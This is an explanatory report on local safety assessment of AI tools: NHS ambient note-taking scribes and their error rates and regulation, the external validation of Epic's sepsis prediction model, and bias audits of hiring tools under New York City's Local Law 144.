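According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health bodies need only "have regard to" the current versions of the standards, although Oskrochi and colleagues describe them as legal requirements. Parliament has since changed the law so that future versions can bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

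### One hazard in both documents

Suppose a patient tells a hospital doctor, "If this turns out to be diabetes, I don't think I could manage the injections." The AI drops the "if", and the draft note reads "Type 2 diabetes, declines insulin." NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, updated in July 2026, warns that the software can mistake a hypothetical statement for a confirmed diagnosis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a draft that wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, an error the doctor rated four out of five for potential harm.

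The developer can test for this hazard before selling the product. It could record 1,000 mock consultations in which patients mention illnesses that they fear, that relatives have had or that a doctor has ruled out. Suppose the first version wrongly records 12 of these illnesses as diagnoses. The developer adds a safeguard that links each diagnosis in the draft to the transcript passage supporting it and holds back any diagnosis without clear support. The next test produces 3 errors. The developer enters both results in its hazard log and notes that a doctor must still check every draft for errors.

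The hospital cannot just adopt the figure of 3 in 1,000, because its patients may talk differently. In a general clinic, perhaps one consultation in ten includes a remark of this kind, so about 3 notes in 10,000 would contain a false diagnosis. In a genetics clinic, where patients discuss illnesses they may never develop, nearly every consultation would include one, so the rate would be about ten times higher. The hospital might reasonably accept the risk in the general clinic and keep the product out of the genetics clinic.

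| Entry in the hazard log | Developer (DCB0129) | Hospital (DCB0160) |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Software drops the "if" | Doctor signs the draft without noticing |
| Evidence | Mock consultations with hypothetical remarks | Sample of the hospital's own notes |
| Measures | Link each diagnosis to the transcript | Train doctors; make them confirm each new diagnosis |
| Remaining risk | Doctor misses the error | Another team treats the patient for diabetes |
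| Monitoring | Complaints from all customers; new test after each update | Regular audit and incident reports |

The hospital could show doctors this example in training, since a false diagnosis in fluent medical English is easy to miss. For the review step, the hospital could set up its record system to prompt the doctor to confirm any diagnosis that is new to the patient's record. This takes a few seconds and makes the doctor look at the most important line in the note.

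The audit is harder to get right. If 3 notes in 1,000 contain a false diagnosis, a random sample of 100 notes has about a 26% chance of including one. The hospital would need to read roughly 1,000 notes for a 95% chance. It could read fewer by checking only the notes that add a new diagnosis against their transcripts, provided it has arranged to keep the transcripts for long enough.

### How often the notes are wrong

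Taylor and colleagues report a trial at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 doctors used one AI note-taker for 7,545 notes over two months in 2024. The doctors rated 356 of the drafts, usually on the day of the visit. They found that 18% left out something they would have included, 11.5% contained something nobody had said, and 9.3% misused or misattributed something that was said. They judged that 5.3% contained an error that would pose a serious risk to the patient if it stayed in the note. At that rate, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts would have contained such an error. But the doctors were volunteers judging their own notes, and most rated fewer than the 20 drafts the researchers had asked for, so the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

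The case of the patient with the hypothetical diabetes belongs in the 9.3%, because she did mention diabetes. Researchers usually keep *hallucination* for content with no basis in the conversation, so a developer could publish a low hallucination rate that leaves out this hazard. A hospital should therefore ask for the rate of misattributed statements as well.

Researchers also count errors in different units. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. Because this rate is per sentence, it can't be compared directly with the 11.5% figure. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are independent, the chance that it contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853²⁰, or about 26%. The clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations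 significant, meaning they could affect the patient's care.

Other studies found the same kinds of error but did not measure a rate that a hospital could use. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six primary care products and found omissions in all of them. In the outpatient trial described in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, 47% of the staff who answered a survey had seen hallucinations, including invented drug allergies. The technology also tended to favour particular diagnoses and their typical features, and one doctor complained that it "jumped to conclusions that were not my own".

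Doctors make mistakes too. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* reports that clinicians who rated summaries of simulated GP records found inaccuracies in those by other clinicians as well as those by AI. The AI's summary got the higher average rating in 25 of 70 cases. Summarising a written record is a different task from summarising a conversation, but a hospital that wants a fair comparison should still audit some notes that its doctors wrote unaided.

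### Whether doctors catch the errors

Both safety cases rely on the doctor's review, but there is little evidence about how well it works. *From authoring to editing* points out that the review protects patients only if doctors read the drafts and are good at finding errors, and that the published research measures neither. Researchers have mostly studied how much time the software saves. The supplier's study cited by Fox and colleagues offers one of the few hints, and it is not reassuring, because clinicians noticed errors in far fewer notes than an automated reviewer did.

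Taylor and colleagues had editing data for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes entirely unedited. Some doctors changed 2% of the words on average, and others changed more than two-thirds. Doctors may have read many of the unedited notes and found nothing to change, since the doctors who rated drafts found nothing wrong with 68% of them. A sudden rise in unedited notes would be more informative, and Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for one.

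The share of errors that doctors catch matters as much as the share of drafts that contain them. If 400 of 7,545 drafts contain a serious error, 40 errors reach patients' records when doctors catch 90% of them, and 200 do when doctors catch half. A hospital could measure the catch rate by giving doctors practice drafts with planted errors, along with the recordings, and counting how many errors they find. It should probably repeat the exercise after six months, when the product is no longer new to doctors and they may trust it more.

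### What the hospital should find out for itself

NHS England's July guidance tells hospitals to ask for the developer's DCB0129 documents and for evidence of the product's accuracy, including tests with the kind of people who will use it. The hospital must also complete its own DCB0160 documents and a data protection assessment. A pilot can last up to four months, and NHS England says hospitals must not use one to get around these requirements.

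Hospitals should also confirm that the product works for patients and staff with different accents. NHS England warns that these products may do less well with regional dialects, people who speak English as a second language and people with speech disorders. It doesn't say how many patients to test or what difference between groups would be too large, so each hospital has to decide. A stroke unit, for example, would want to include patients with aphasia, a language disorder that strokes often cause, because the product could fail most of them and still do well on average across the hospital.

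Interpreted consultations are another local condition worth testing. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two products on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One product carried 11 of the errors into its notes and the other 12, including eight and ten, respectively, of the ten errors in translating the patient's words. These numbers are small, but the hazard is unusually hard to control because a doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language cannot notice the errors when reading the draft. A hospital could have a second interpreter check a sample of recordings, or not use the product in these consultations.

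Once the product is in use, NHS England wants the hospital to collect and analyse monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. The developer has an interest in good results and may be unable to supply the data the hospital needs. At UC Davis, the editing figures came from the vendor, which could provide note-level figures for only 13% of the notes because of technical problems. Independent monitoring doesn't require access to the model. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a medical group that couldn't inspect the proprietary software, so its clinicians audited random notes instead. Taylor and colleagues' survey took a median of 38 seconds to fill in. At that rate, if 30 doctors each rated 20 notes, they would spend just over six hours in total.

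### What a listing in the registry is worth

NHS England launched its registry of note-taking suppliers in January 2026 with 19 companies, and by October it listed 30. The suppliers certify themselves. NHS England carries out only "preliminary completion checks" on what they submit and does not endorse any supplier.

Like an entry in the EU's database, a listing shows that the developer has claimed to meet the criteria. It also shows that the developer has submitted evidence that looks complete, which NHS organisations can read online without asking each developer for it. A hospital cannot infer from the listing that anyone at NHS England found the hazard log convincing, that the log describes the version now on sale, or that the product suits the hospital's own patients.

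NHS England's wording could lead people to expect more of the registry. It describes the registry as an "accepted list of suppliers", and its announcement, *NHS backs AI notetaking to free up more face-to-face care* (2026), urged NHS organisations to use it and referred to software that writes summaries accurately. A busy manager could understandably assume that someone had checked the accuracy.

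The date of a listing matters too, because the requirements have changed. In October 2025, NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) announced that suppliers would have to hold class 1 medical device status, whereas the July 2026 guidance calls for registration with the medicines regulator only where applicable. The registry also relies on a general NHS questionnaire for digital products. According to HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed to create “simpler, more trusted pathway”* (2026), a shorter version replaced it in April 2026, and the developer's clinical safety officer no longer needs to have taken the NHS training course. A hospital should therefore check when the developer submitted its evidence and whether the developer has updated it since.

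### When a note-taker is a medical device

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK. Whether a note-taker counts as one in Great Britain depends on its intended purpose, which the developer sets through its instructions, labels and advertising. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. Software that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a device, and it can also produce transcripts, draft letters and suggested codes for conditions somebody explicitly mentioned without becoming one. A note-taker becomes a device if the developer intends it to suggest diagnoses, or to order tests without a clinician's approval.

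Advertising alone can make a note-taking product a medical device. Two of the MHRA's examples have the same function, summarising conversations, but one is a medical device because its developer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A disclaimer doesn't change a product's status if the developer makes medical claims elsewhere. A product with an "insights" button that proposes diagnoses is also a device, even if the button has a warning that doctors should not rely on it.

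An approved body, the British counterpart of an EU notified body, must certify any device in class IIa or above. In the lowest class, the developer can declare compliance itself. So a salesperson may correctly call a note-taker a registered medical device even though no outsider has examined it.

The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objects that similar products could face different rules because of how companies market them. It argues that a summary which informs a diagnosis is decision support "in all but name". According to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*, other critics say the ruling relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training in assessing. The MHRA answers that being useful to a diagnosis doesn't give something a medical purpose, since otherwise software that reproduces a medical textbook would also be a device. This legal line is reasonable, but a false diagnosis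 of diabetes is just as dangerous in a product that isn't regulated as a device. The two safety cases for a plain note-taker must therefore cover risks that device certification would otherwise help to check.

A hospital should read the developer's website as well as its manual, because a medical claim in either can make the product a medical device. It also needs to check again whenever the developer adds a feature. Doctors can misuse a product meant only for summaries by typing an instruction such as "list the likely diagnoses". The MHRA doesn't think such misuse automatically changes the product's intended purpose, but it expects developers to design safeguards against it. The hospital can test those safeguards in a few minutes by typing the same instruction.

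### How many hospitals have the documents

In early 2025, Oskrochi and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England, asking how many digital tools they used and which had the two safety case reports. Replies came from 204 organisations, and 178 gave figures, covering 14,747 deployments. The study counted a product once for every organisation that used it. Among the deployments for which organisations could give details, 17.3% had both reports, 70.1% had neither, and 8.7% had a report from the developer but none from the hospital.

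Missing paperwork doesn't prove that a tool is dangerous. Many of the tools are old, and some hospitals may have done the work without recording it. The study left out GP practices, and it covered all kinds of digital tools, so it doesn't show how hospitals treat AI note-takers in particular. Two of the researchers also sell clinical safety services. But the true position may well be worse than the figures suggest, because the researchers counted reports without judging their quality. They know of hospitals that barely changed a template or used another organisation's safety case unaltered.

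The developer's report is the easier of the two to get, because the hospital only has to ask for it. Yet about three-quarters of the deployments had no record of one. One organisation said it didn't request the report because suppliers "should provide this by default". Others didn't know which reports they had. Doncaster and Bassetlaw Teaching Hospitals (2025), for example, reported 30 systems in use but had no validated data on how many had both reports.

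Lack of staff is part of the explanation. A follow-up study, summarised in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, found that NHS trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent clinical safety officers. The average trust in the original study had 107 digital tools, which leaves fewer than three working days of officer time a year for each. Oskrochi and colleagues put the officers' usual training at 9 to 12 hours. Even so, 13 organisations had both reports for every tool they used, including one with 50 tools.

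The researchers want products to be assessed centrally, risk to be managed locally, and developers' reports to be kept in a public database. This seems sensible, since overworked safety officers would no longer have to repeat one another's checks and would have more time for their own clinics.

### Who pays when a note harms a patient

A hospital owes its patients a *non-delegable* duty of care, meaning one it cannot pass on to anyone else. It can pay another company to do part of the work, but it may still have to compensate the patient if that company does the work badly. NHS England bases this on the fact that the hospital, or the GP practice, keeps control of the patient's treatment. It also warns that the law on AI in the NHS is "largely uncharted", with few court cases to go by. It thinks the hospital may be liable if nobody can establish who else was at fault, or if the developer has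 too little insurance.

A contract can decide who bears the cost in the end, but it doesn't limit what the patient can claim from the hospital. Suppose doctors treat the patient for diabetes because of the false diagnosis, and a court awards her £400,000 against the hospital. The developer has agreed to reimburse the hospital for losses its software causes, up to £250,000. The hospital pays her the full £400,000, recovers £250,000 and bears the other £150,000. If the developer is insolvent and has no insurance, the hospital bears the full £400,000. The hospital should therefore ask for proof of insurance as well as a promise to pay.

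Contracts can also give hospitals rights that help prevent the harm. In a joint letter in July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA told hospital boards to make sure they have the right to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the developer updates the AI model. Without these rights, a hospital could be left with a safety case for a version of the product that the developer has since replaced.

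The hospital's own changes can weaken its claim against the developer. If the hospital designs a note template with a compulsory "Diagnosis" field, the software may fill the field with whatever illness the patient mentioned, and the developer will blame the template for the error. NHS England advises hospitals to settle responsibility for such templates in the contract.

A hospital without a DCB0160 assessment could face high costs in court. Oskrochi and colleagues expect injured patients to cite the missing assessment as evidence that the hospital was reckless. The developer could make the same argument when the hospital asks for its money back, especially if the developer had warned in its own report that a doctor must check every diagnosis.

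## A hospital sepsis predictor: testing the developer's figures on local patients

NHS hospitals are expected to make their own case that a product is safe enough for their patients. In the United States, hundreds of hospitals were already using a sepsis prediction tool when researchers published what they described as its first independent test. They found the tool much less accurate than its developer's figures suggested.

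Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) reports that sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals. Patients who get antibiotics and fluids early are less likely to die, so a few hours' warning could save lives.

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a formula that turns information in a patient's record into a score from 0 to 100 and updates it every few minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and a score at or above it triggers an alert. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

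The usual measure of such a model is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Epic reported figures between 0.76 and 0.83 in documents that customers could read, but no outsider had checked the figures.

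### The Michigan test

In a 2021 paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, researchers at the University of Michigan reviewed 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. They counted a stay as involving sepsis if it met federal surveillance criteria, or if it had diagnosis codes backed by signs of inflammation and organ failure. They found sepsis in 2,552 of the stays (6.6%).

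The AUROC was 0.63. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* gives the other results, at the hospital's alert threshold of 6:

- The *sensitivity*, the share of patients with sepsis who triggered an alert, was 33%. The model missed the other 67%.
- The *specificity*, the share of patients without sepsis who triggered no alert, was 83%.
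- The *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that were right, was 12%.
- The *negative predictive value*, the share of patients without an alert who had no sepsis, was 95%.

The model raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Among patients without an alert, 95% had no sepsis, compared with 93.4% of all patients, so doctors could learn very little from the absence of an alert.

### Why most of the alerts were wrong

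A specificity of 83% doesn't sound bad either. But patients without sepsis outnumber patients with it by about fourteen to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. The share of alerts that are right is

(sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of all patients who get sepsis. The table applies Michigan's sensitivity and specificity to 10,000 stays, first at Michigan's prevalence and then at a hospital with half as much sepsis.

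| | Michigan's prevalence (6.6%) | Half the prevalence (3.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 660 | 330 |
| True alerts (33% of them) | 218 | 109 |
| Patients without sepsis | 9,340 | 9,670 |
| False alerts (17% of them) | 1,588 | 1,644 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 12.1% | 6.2% |

The second hospital's staff would answer nearly as many alerts (1,753 instead of 1,806) but find half as many patients with sepsis. A hospital can do this calculation before installing the predictor if it knows its own sepsis rate.

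The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital, but they often differ. IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common. A hospital with half of Michigan's sepsis rate might therefore do better than 6.2%, but it would have to test the model to find out.

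### How an honest figure can fail locally

Epic got a higher figure than Michigan did, but IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently. Epic had used billing codes, which can leave out the patients who most need an alert because nobody has recognised their sepsis.

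The choice of sepsis definition makes a large difference to the results, even when everything else is the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They counted 5,832 cases of sepsis under one definition, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. The AUROC of Epic's newer model was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively, and a developer could truthfully quote any of these figures.

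Accuracy also varies with the patients. In the nine-hospital study, the original model did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Dutta and colleagues found that the newer model predicted sepsis within the next eight hours better in the emergency department (0.90) than on the wards (0.82) or in intensive care (0.76). A developer that tested mainly on emergency patients would overestimate the model's accuracy on a cancer ward.

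Epic's newer model in effect requires a prompt blood count, and can fail when the result arrives late. Epic advises against using the model's scores in the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, and laboratories vary in how quickly they produce one. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 30.1% at Michigan. When the researchers set the threshold to catch 60% of the remaining cases at Michigan, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there (0.6 × 0.7).

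The most serious problem is that an alert can come after clinicians have acted. Kamran and colleagues tested the original model on 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. The AUROC was 0.87 when they used every score up to discharge, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they used only scores from before clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment, such as a blood culture or antibiotics.

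The original model used antibiotics as an input, which helps explain the drop. When a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered antibiotics, the score rose, so the resulting alert could simply repeat her suspicion. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

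A hospital that asks a developer for an AUROC should also ask how the developer defined sepsis, which patients it tested the predictor on, and whether it counted scores from after treatment began.

### Epic's reply and its second model

Epic answered that the researchers had ignored the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. It said their threshold was low and would suit a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients. Ward doctors and nurses, it said, would want a higher threshold to reduce false alarms.

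This is a weak defence of the model's accuracy. Michigan used this threshold in practice, and Kamran and colleagues note that it was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have missed even more sepsis cases. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it from 0.63 to 0.76.

Epic's argument about usefulness was better. In a statement quoted by Jercich, the company said the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. That is one such patient for every 38 stays with an alert. If a nurse spent ten minutes on each alert, finding one of these patients would take a little over six hours, which could well be worth it. But this assumes that each stay has only one alert and that nurses keep responding when 88% of the alerts are false. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers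 Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports a much heavier workload, 109 evaluations per case, if staff want to find patients who will develop sepsis within four hours.

Epic also said, correctly, that each health system needs to set its own thresholds to balance missed cases against false alarms. To do this, a hospital needs results from its own patients, because otherwise it can only guess how many of each a given threshold will produce.

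In 2022 Epic released a second version, which a hospital can train on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each trained it this way. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, so Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86 were about right this time. The first version, which ran in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations still used the first.

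The new version is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and MetroHealth, a public-service hospital in Cleveland, needed 35. Michigan would have missed more cases with MetroHealth's threshold, and MetroHealth would have had more false alarms with Michigan's. At their own thresholds, 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 20% at MetroHealth. MetroHealth's share was higher even though sepsis was less than half as common there, because its specificity was 96%, compared with 83% at Michigan.

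Those percentages count the model as correct if a patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. If only sepsis within the next 12 hours counts, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for every true case. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports an AUROC for version 2 of 0.86 counted per patient but only 0.62 counted per prediction, which is closer to what a nurse experiences on a shift.

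### Running a silent trial

In a *silent trial*, the model scores real patients as they come through the hospital, but clinicians don't see the scores. Dutta and colleagues ran one from March to August 2024, before deciding whether to use version 2, which they had trained on about 250,000 of the group's earlier encounters. The system stored a score for every adult patient every 15 minutes.

A hospital that wants to do the same could proceed as follows.

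1. Write down the definition of sepsis, the thresholds under consideration and the result that would make the hospital reject the model.
2. Run the model with the scores hidden, using the same live data it would have in normal use.
3. Identify the patients who had sepsis, and check some records by hand. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 to confirm that their database queries were accurate.
4. Calculate the sensitivity and the share of alerts that are right, counting only scores from before the first relevant test or treatment.
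5. Count the alerts per shift and ask the staff who would answer them whether they could cope.

Hospitals have to hide the scores during the trial because alerts change the result. Many definitions of sepsis depend partly on whether a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a sepsis case and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their figures. They could not test both versions with the scores hidden because the four health systems already depended on the alerts. Hospitals should therefore run the trial before they turn on a model's alerts and clinicians come to depend on them.

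The length of the trial depends on the number of sepsis cases, which is much smaller than the number of patients. Suppose a hospital expects a sensitivity of about 60% and wants to measure it to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The standard formula gives

1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1² ≈ 93 cases.

A sample of 93 cases is enough to distinguish a model that catches 60% of cases from one that catches 33%, as at Michigan, but not to choose between two decent models. For a margin of error of 5 percentage points, the hospital would need 369 cases. Mass General Brigham's nine hospitals saw that many about every eleven days under the broadest of the three definitions. Its two critical access hospitals (very small, remote hospitals) had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. One hospital of that size would need about ten months to reach 93 cases and more than three years to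 reach 369.

False alarms are much quicker to measure. Such a hospital sees about 1,000 patients a month, so if 10% of them trigger an alert, it has 300 alerts to examine after three months. If 15 of those are correct, the true share of correct alerts is probably between 2.5% and 7.5%. A small hospital can therefore learn fairly soon whether the alerts would overwhelm its staff, even if it can't yet tell how many cases the model misses.

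A hospital should repeat the test when the developer updates the model, when the hospital retrains it or extends it to a new kind of ward, and when the laboratory changes how quickly it returns results. Between these tests, the hospital can monitor the model's performance for gradual decline. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the AUROC every week and found no decline, but their trial lasted less than six months, which is too short to show much about later years. A yearly check seems a reasonable minimum for a model that affects treatment.

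### How many American hospitals test

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah et al., 2025) reports a national survey in which 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy on their own data, and 74% had tested for bias, such as more false alarms for one race than another. Fewer had tested all or most of their models, 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias, though both shares had risen since 2023.

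| Tested or monitored all or most models, 2024 | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

The largest gap in local testing is between independent hospitals and members of a group. Hospital size matters much less, presumably because a small hospital in a large group can use the group's data scientists. Hospitals with high operating margins were also more likely to test locally, according to Healthcare Dive's summary of a study of the 2023 survey. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports the same of hospitals that build their own models. Building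 and testing a model take similar skills, which probably explains the difference.

These figures may well overstate how much testing hospitals do. About half of the hospitals answered the survey, which did not ask how they had tested. A hospital that looked at twenty alerts and one that ran a six-month silent trial could both answer that they had evaluated the model. In 2024, 15% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital had tested for accuracy.

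### The Joint Commission's guidance

The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) develops good practice with hospitals, technology companies and patient groups. In September 2025 they published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* advises hospitals to ask the developer, before buying a tool, how the developer tested it for the intended use and checked it for bias, and whether the developer is willing to tune or validate it on a sample that represents the hospital's patients.

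Once the tool is in use, the hospital should monitor it, more often if it influences clinical decisions than if it only helps with paperwork. Developers should tell the people responsible for monitoring about updates that might call for an extra check. Under the guidance, the hospital may get help with monitoring from the developer or another company, but they should agree on who does it when they negotiate the contract.

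This sensible advice would have prompted a buyer of the first Epic model to ask most of the right questions. But it is voluntary, and it doesn't specify how many cases a test needs, which scores to leave out or how poor a result should stop a hospital from using a tool. A hospital could follow it and still run a test that is far too small.

CHAI followed it with more detailed playbooks in 2026. In June that year, the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for hospitals (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the programme assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual AI products.

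### Whether small hospitals can do this

A hospital with 20 beds and no data scientist could reasonably object that it cannot run a proper trial. Waiting three years for 369 cases would fail the cost-of-precaution test, since the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. Insisting on a trial could also leave small hospitals without useful tools. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals' Predictive AI Gap* (2025) warns that when rural and independent hospitals serving vulnerable people fall behind in technology, their patients' care can suffer.

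The editorial published with the Michigan study, which Fierce Healthcare quotes, said that health systems must support data scientists who can evaluate such models. It also predicted that local testing would become harder, perhaps impossible, as models grow more complex. Developers would then have more responsibility to publish how their models perform and in which settings, or to provide code and data on request so others can check.

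Small hospitals could solve much of the problem by testing the predictor together. Ten hospitals with about nine sepsis cases a month each would reach 369 cases in about four months. There is some evidence that results would carry over from one hospital to another. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 at the two critical access hospitals and 0.88 at the academic centres, under the same definition. But pooled figures can hide large differences between hospitals, as the specificities at Michigan and MetroHealth show. The hospitals in a pool should therefore be similar, and each should get its own results as well as the average.

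Developers are well placed to organise this, since 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI in the 2024 survey used models from the company that supplied their record software. That company has an interest in a good result, so the hospitals or an independent body should choose the definition of sepsis and decide which scores count. The developer should then publish the worst results along with the average, so buyers know how badly the model can perform.

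The small hospital could still do a few checks without a data scientist. It can work out its sepsis rate, measure how long its laboratory takes to return a blood count, and run the alerts silently for three months to count how many there are and how many are correct.

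## Hiring tools: when an employer may rely on an audit of someone else's data

Under New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated tool to screen job applicants only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The audit can use data from other employers' applicants, but an employer that has already used the tool must contribute its own data.

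The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 2023), makes the employer responsible for ensuring an audit took place. The developer can arrange one but doesn't have to, whereas under the EU's AI Act the developer must vouch for a hiring tool before selling it.

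The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the developer or have a financial interest in either. But the city doesn't approve auditors, so an employer has no official list to consult. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let auditors decide how they access the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it.

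### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group.

Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool selects 80 of the men and 45 of the women for interview. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75. The auditor calculates the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Asian women.

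A traditional rule of thumb in American employment law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, and the city's guidance confirms that the law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) includes an example in which Asian women have a ratio of 0.33 on a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". An employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

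For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a large difference among the top applicants. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, women get interviews at 0.11 times the rate of men.

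The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability, and it doesn't measure whether the tool picks good workers. A tool that chose applicants at random would normally do very well in a large enough audit.

### When other employers' data is enough

The city's rule depends on whether the employer has used the tool before and how much data it has. *Test data* here means any data that doesn't come from real use of the tool, such as invented applications.

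| Employer's situation | Audit using other employers' data | Audit using test data |
|---|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Allowed | Allowed |
| Has used it for six months and has too little data for a significant result | Allowed if the employer adds its own data | Allowed |
| Has used it for three years and has enough data | Allowed if the employer adds its own data | Not allowed |

An employer with enough data can also have an audit based only on its own applicants. Each audit is valid for a year, so a new customer can rely on other employers' results for its first year.

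The city doesn't explain why it wants the employer's own data, but the reason is probably the same one hospitals have for validating tools locally. A tool's effect depends on who applies, what the job is and how high the employer sets the cut-off. Other employers' results may be the best evidence available until the employer has used the tool and has data on its own applicants.

The rule is easy to weaken. The city hasn't defined a "statistically significant" audit, so the auditor decides when an employer has enough data. Auditors aren't allowed to guess applicants' race or sex from information such as their names. If an employer doesn't collect data on race and sex, the guidance lets it use test data, for which the city has set no standards. An employer that never asks applicants about race or sex might therefore never see its own impact ratios.

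### A pooled audit can hide a bad result

Suppose ten employers use the same tool and give their data to one auditor. Nine of them hire office staff, and the tenth runs a warehouse and has set the tool to favour applicants without gaps in their work history.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine office employers | 720 of 1,800 (40%) | 720 of 1,800 (40%) | 1.00 |
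| Warehouse | 100 of 200 (50%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 0.50 |
| All ten | 820 of 2,000 (41%) | 770 of 2,000 (38.5%) | 0.94 |

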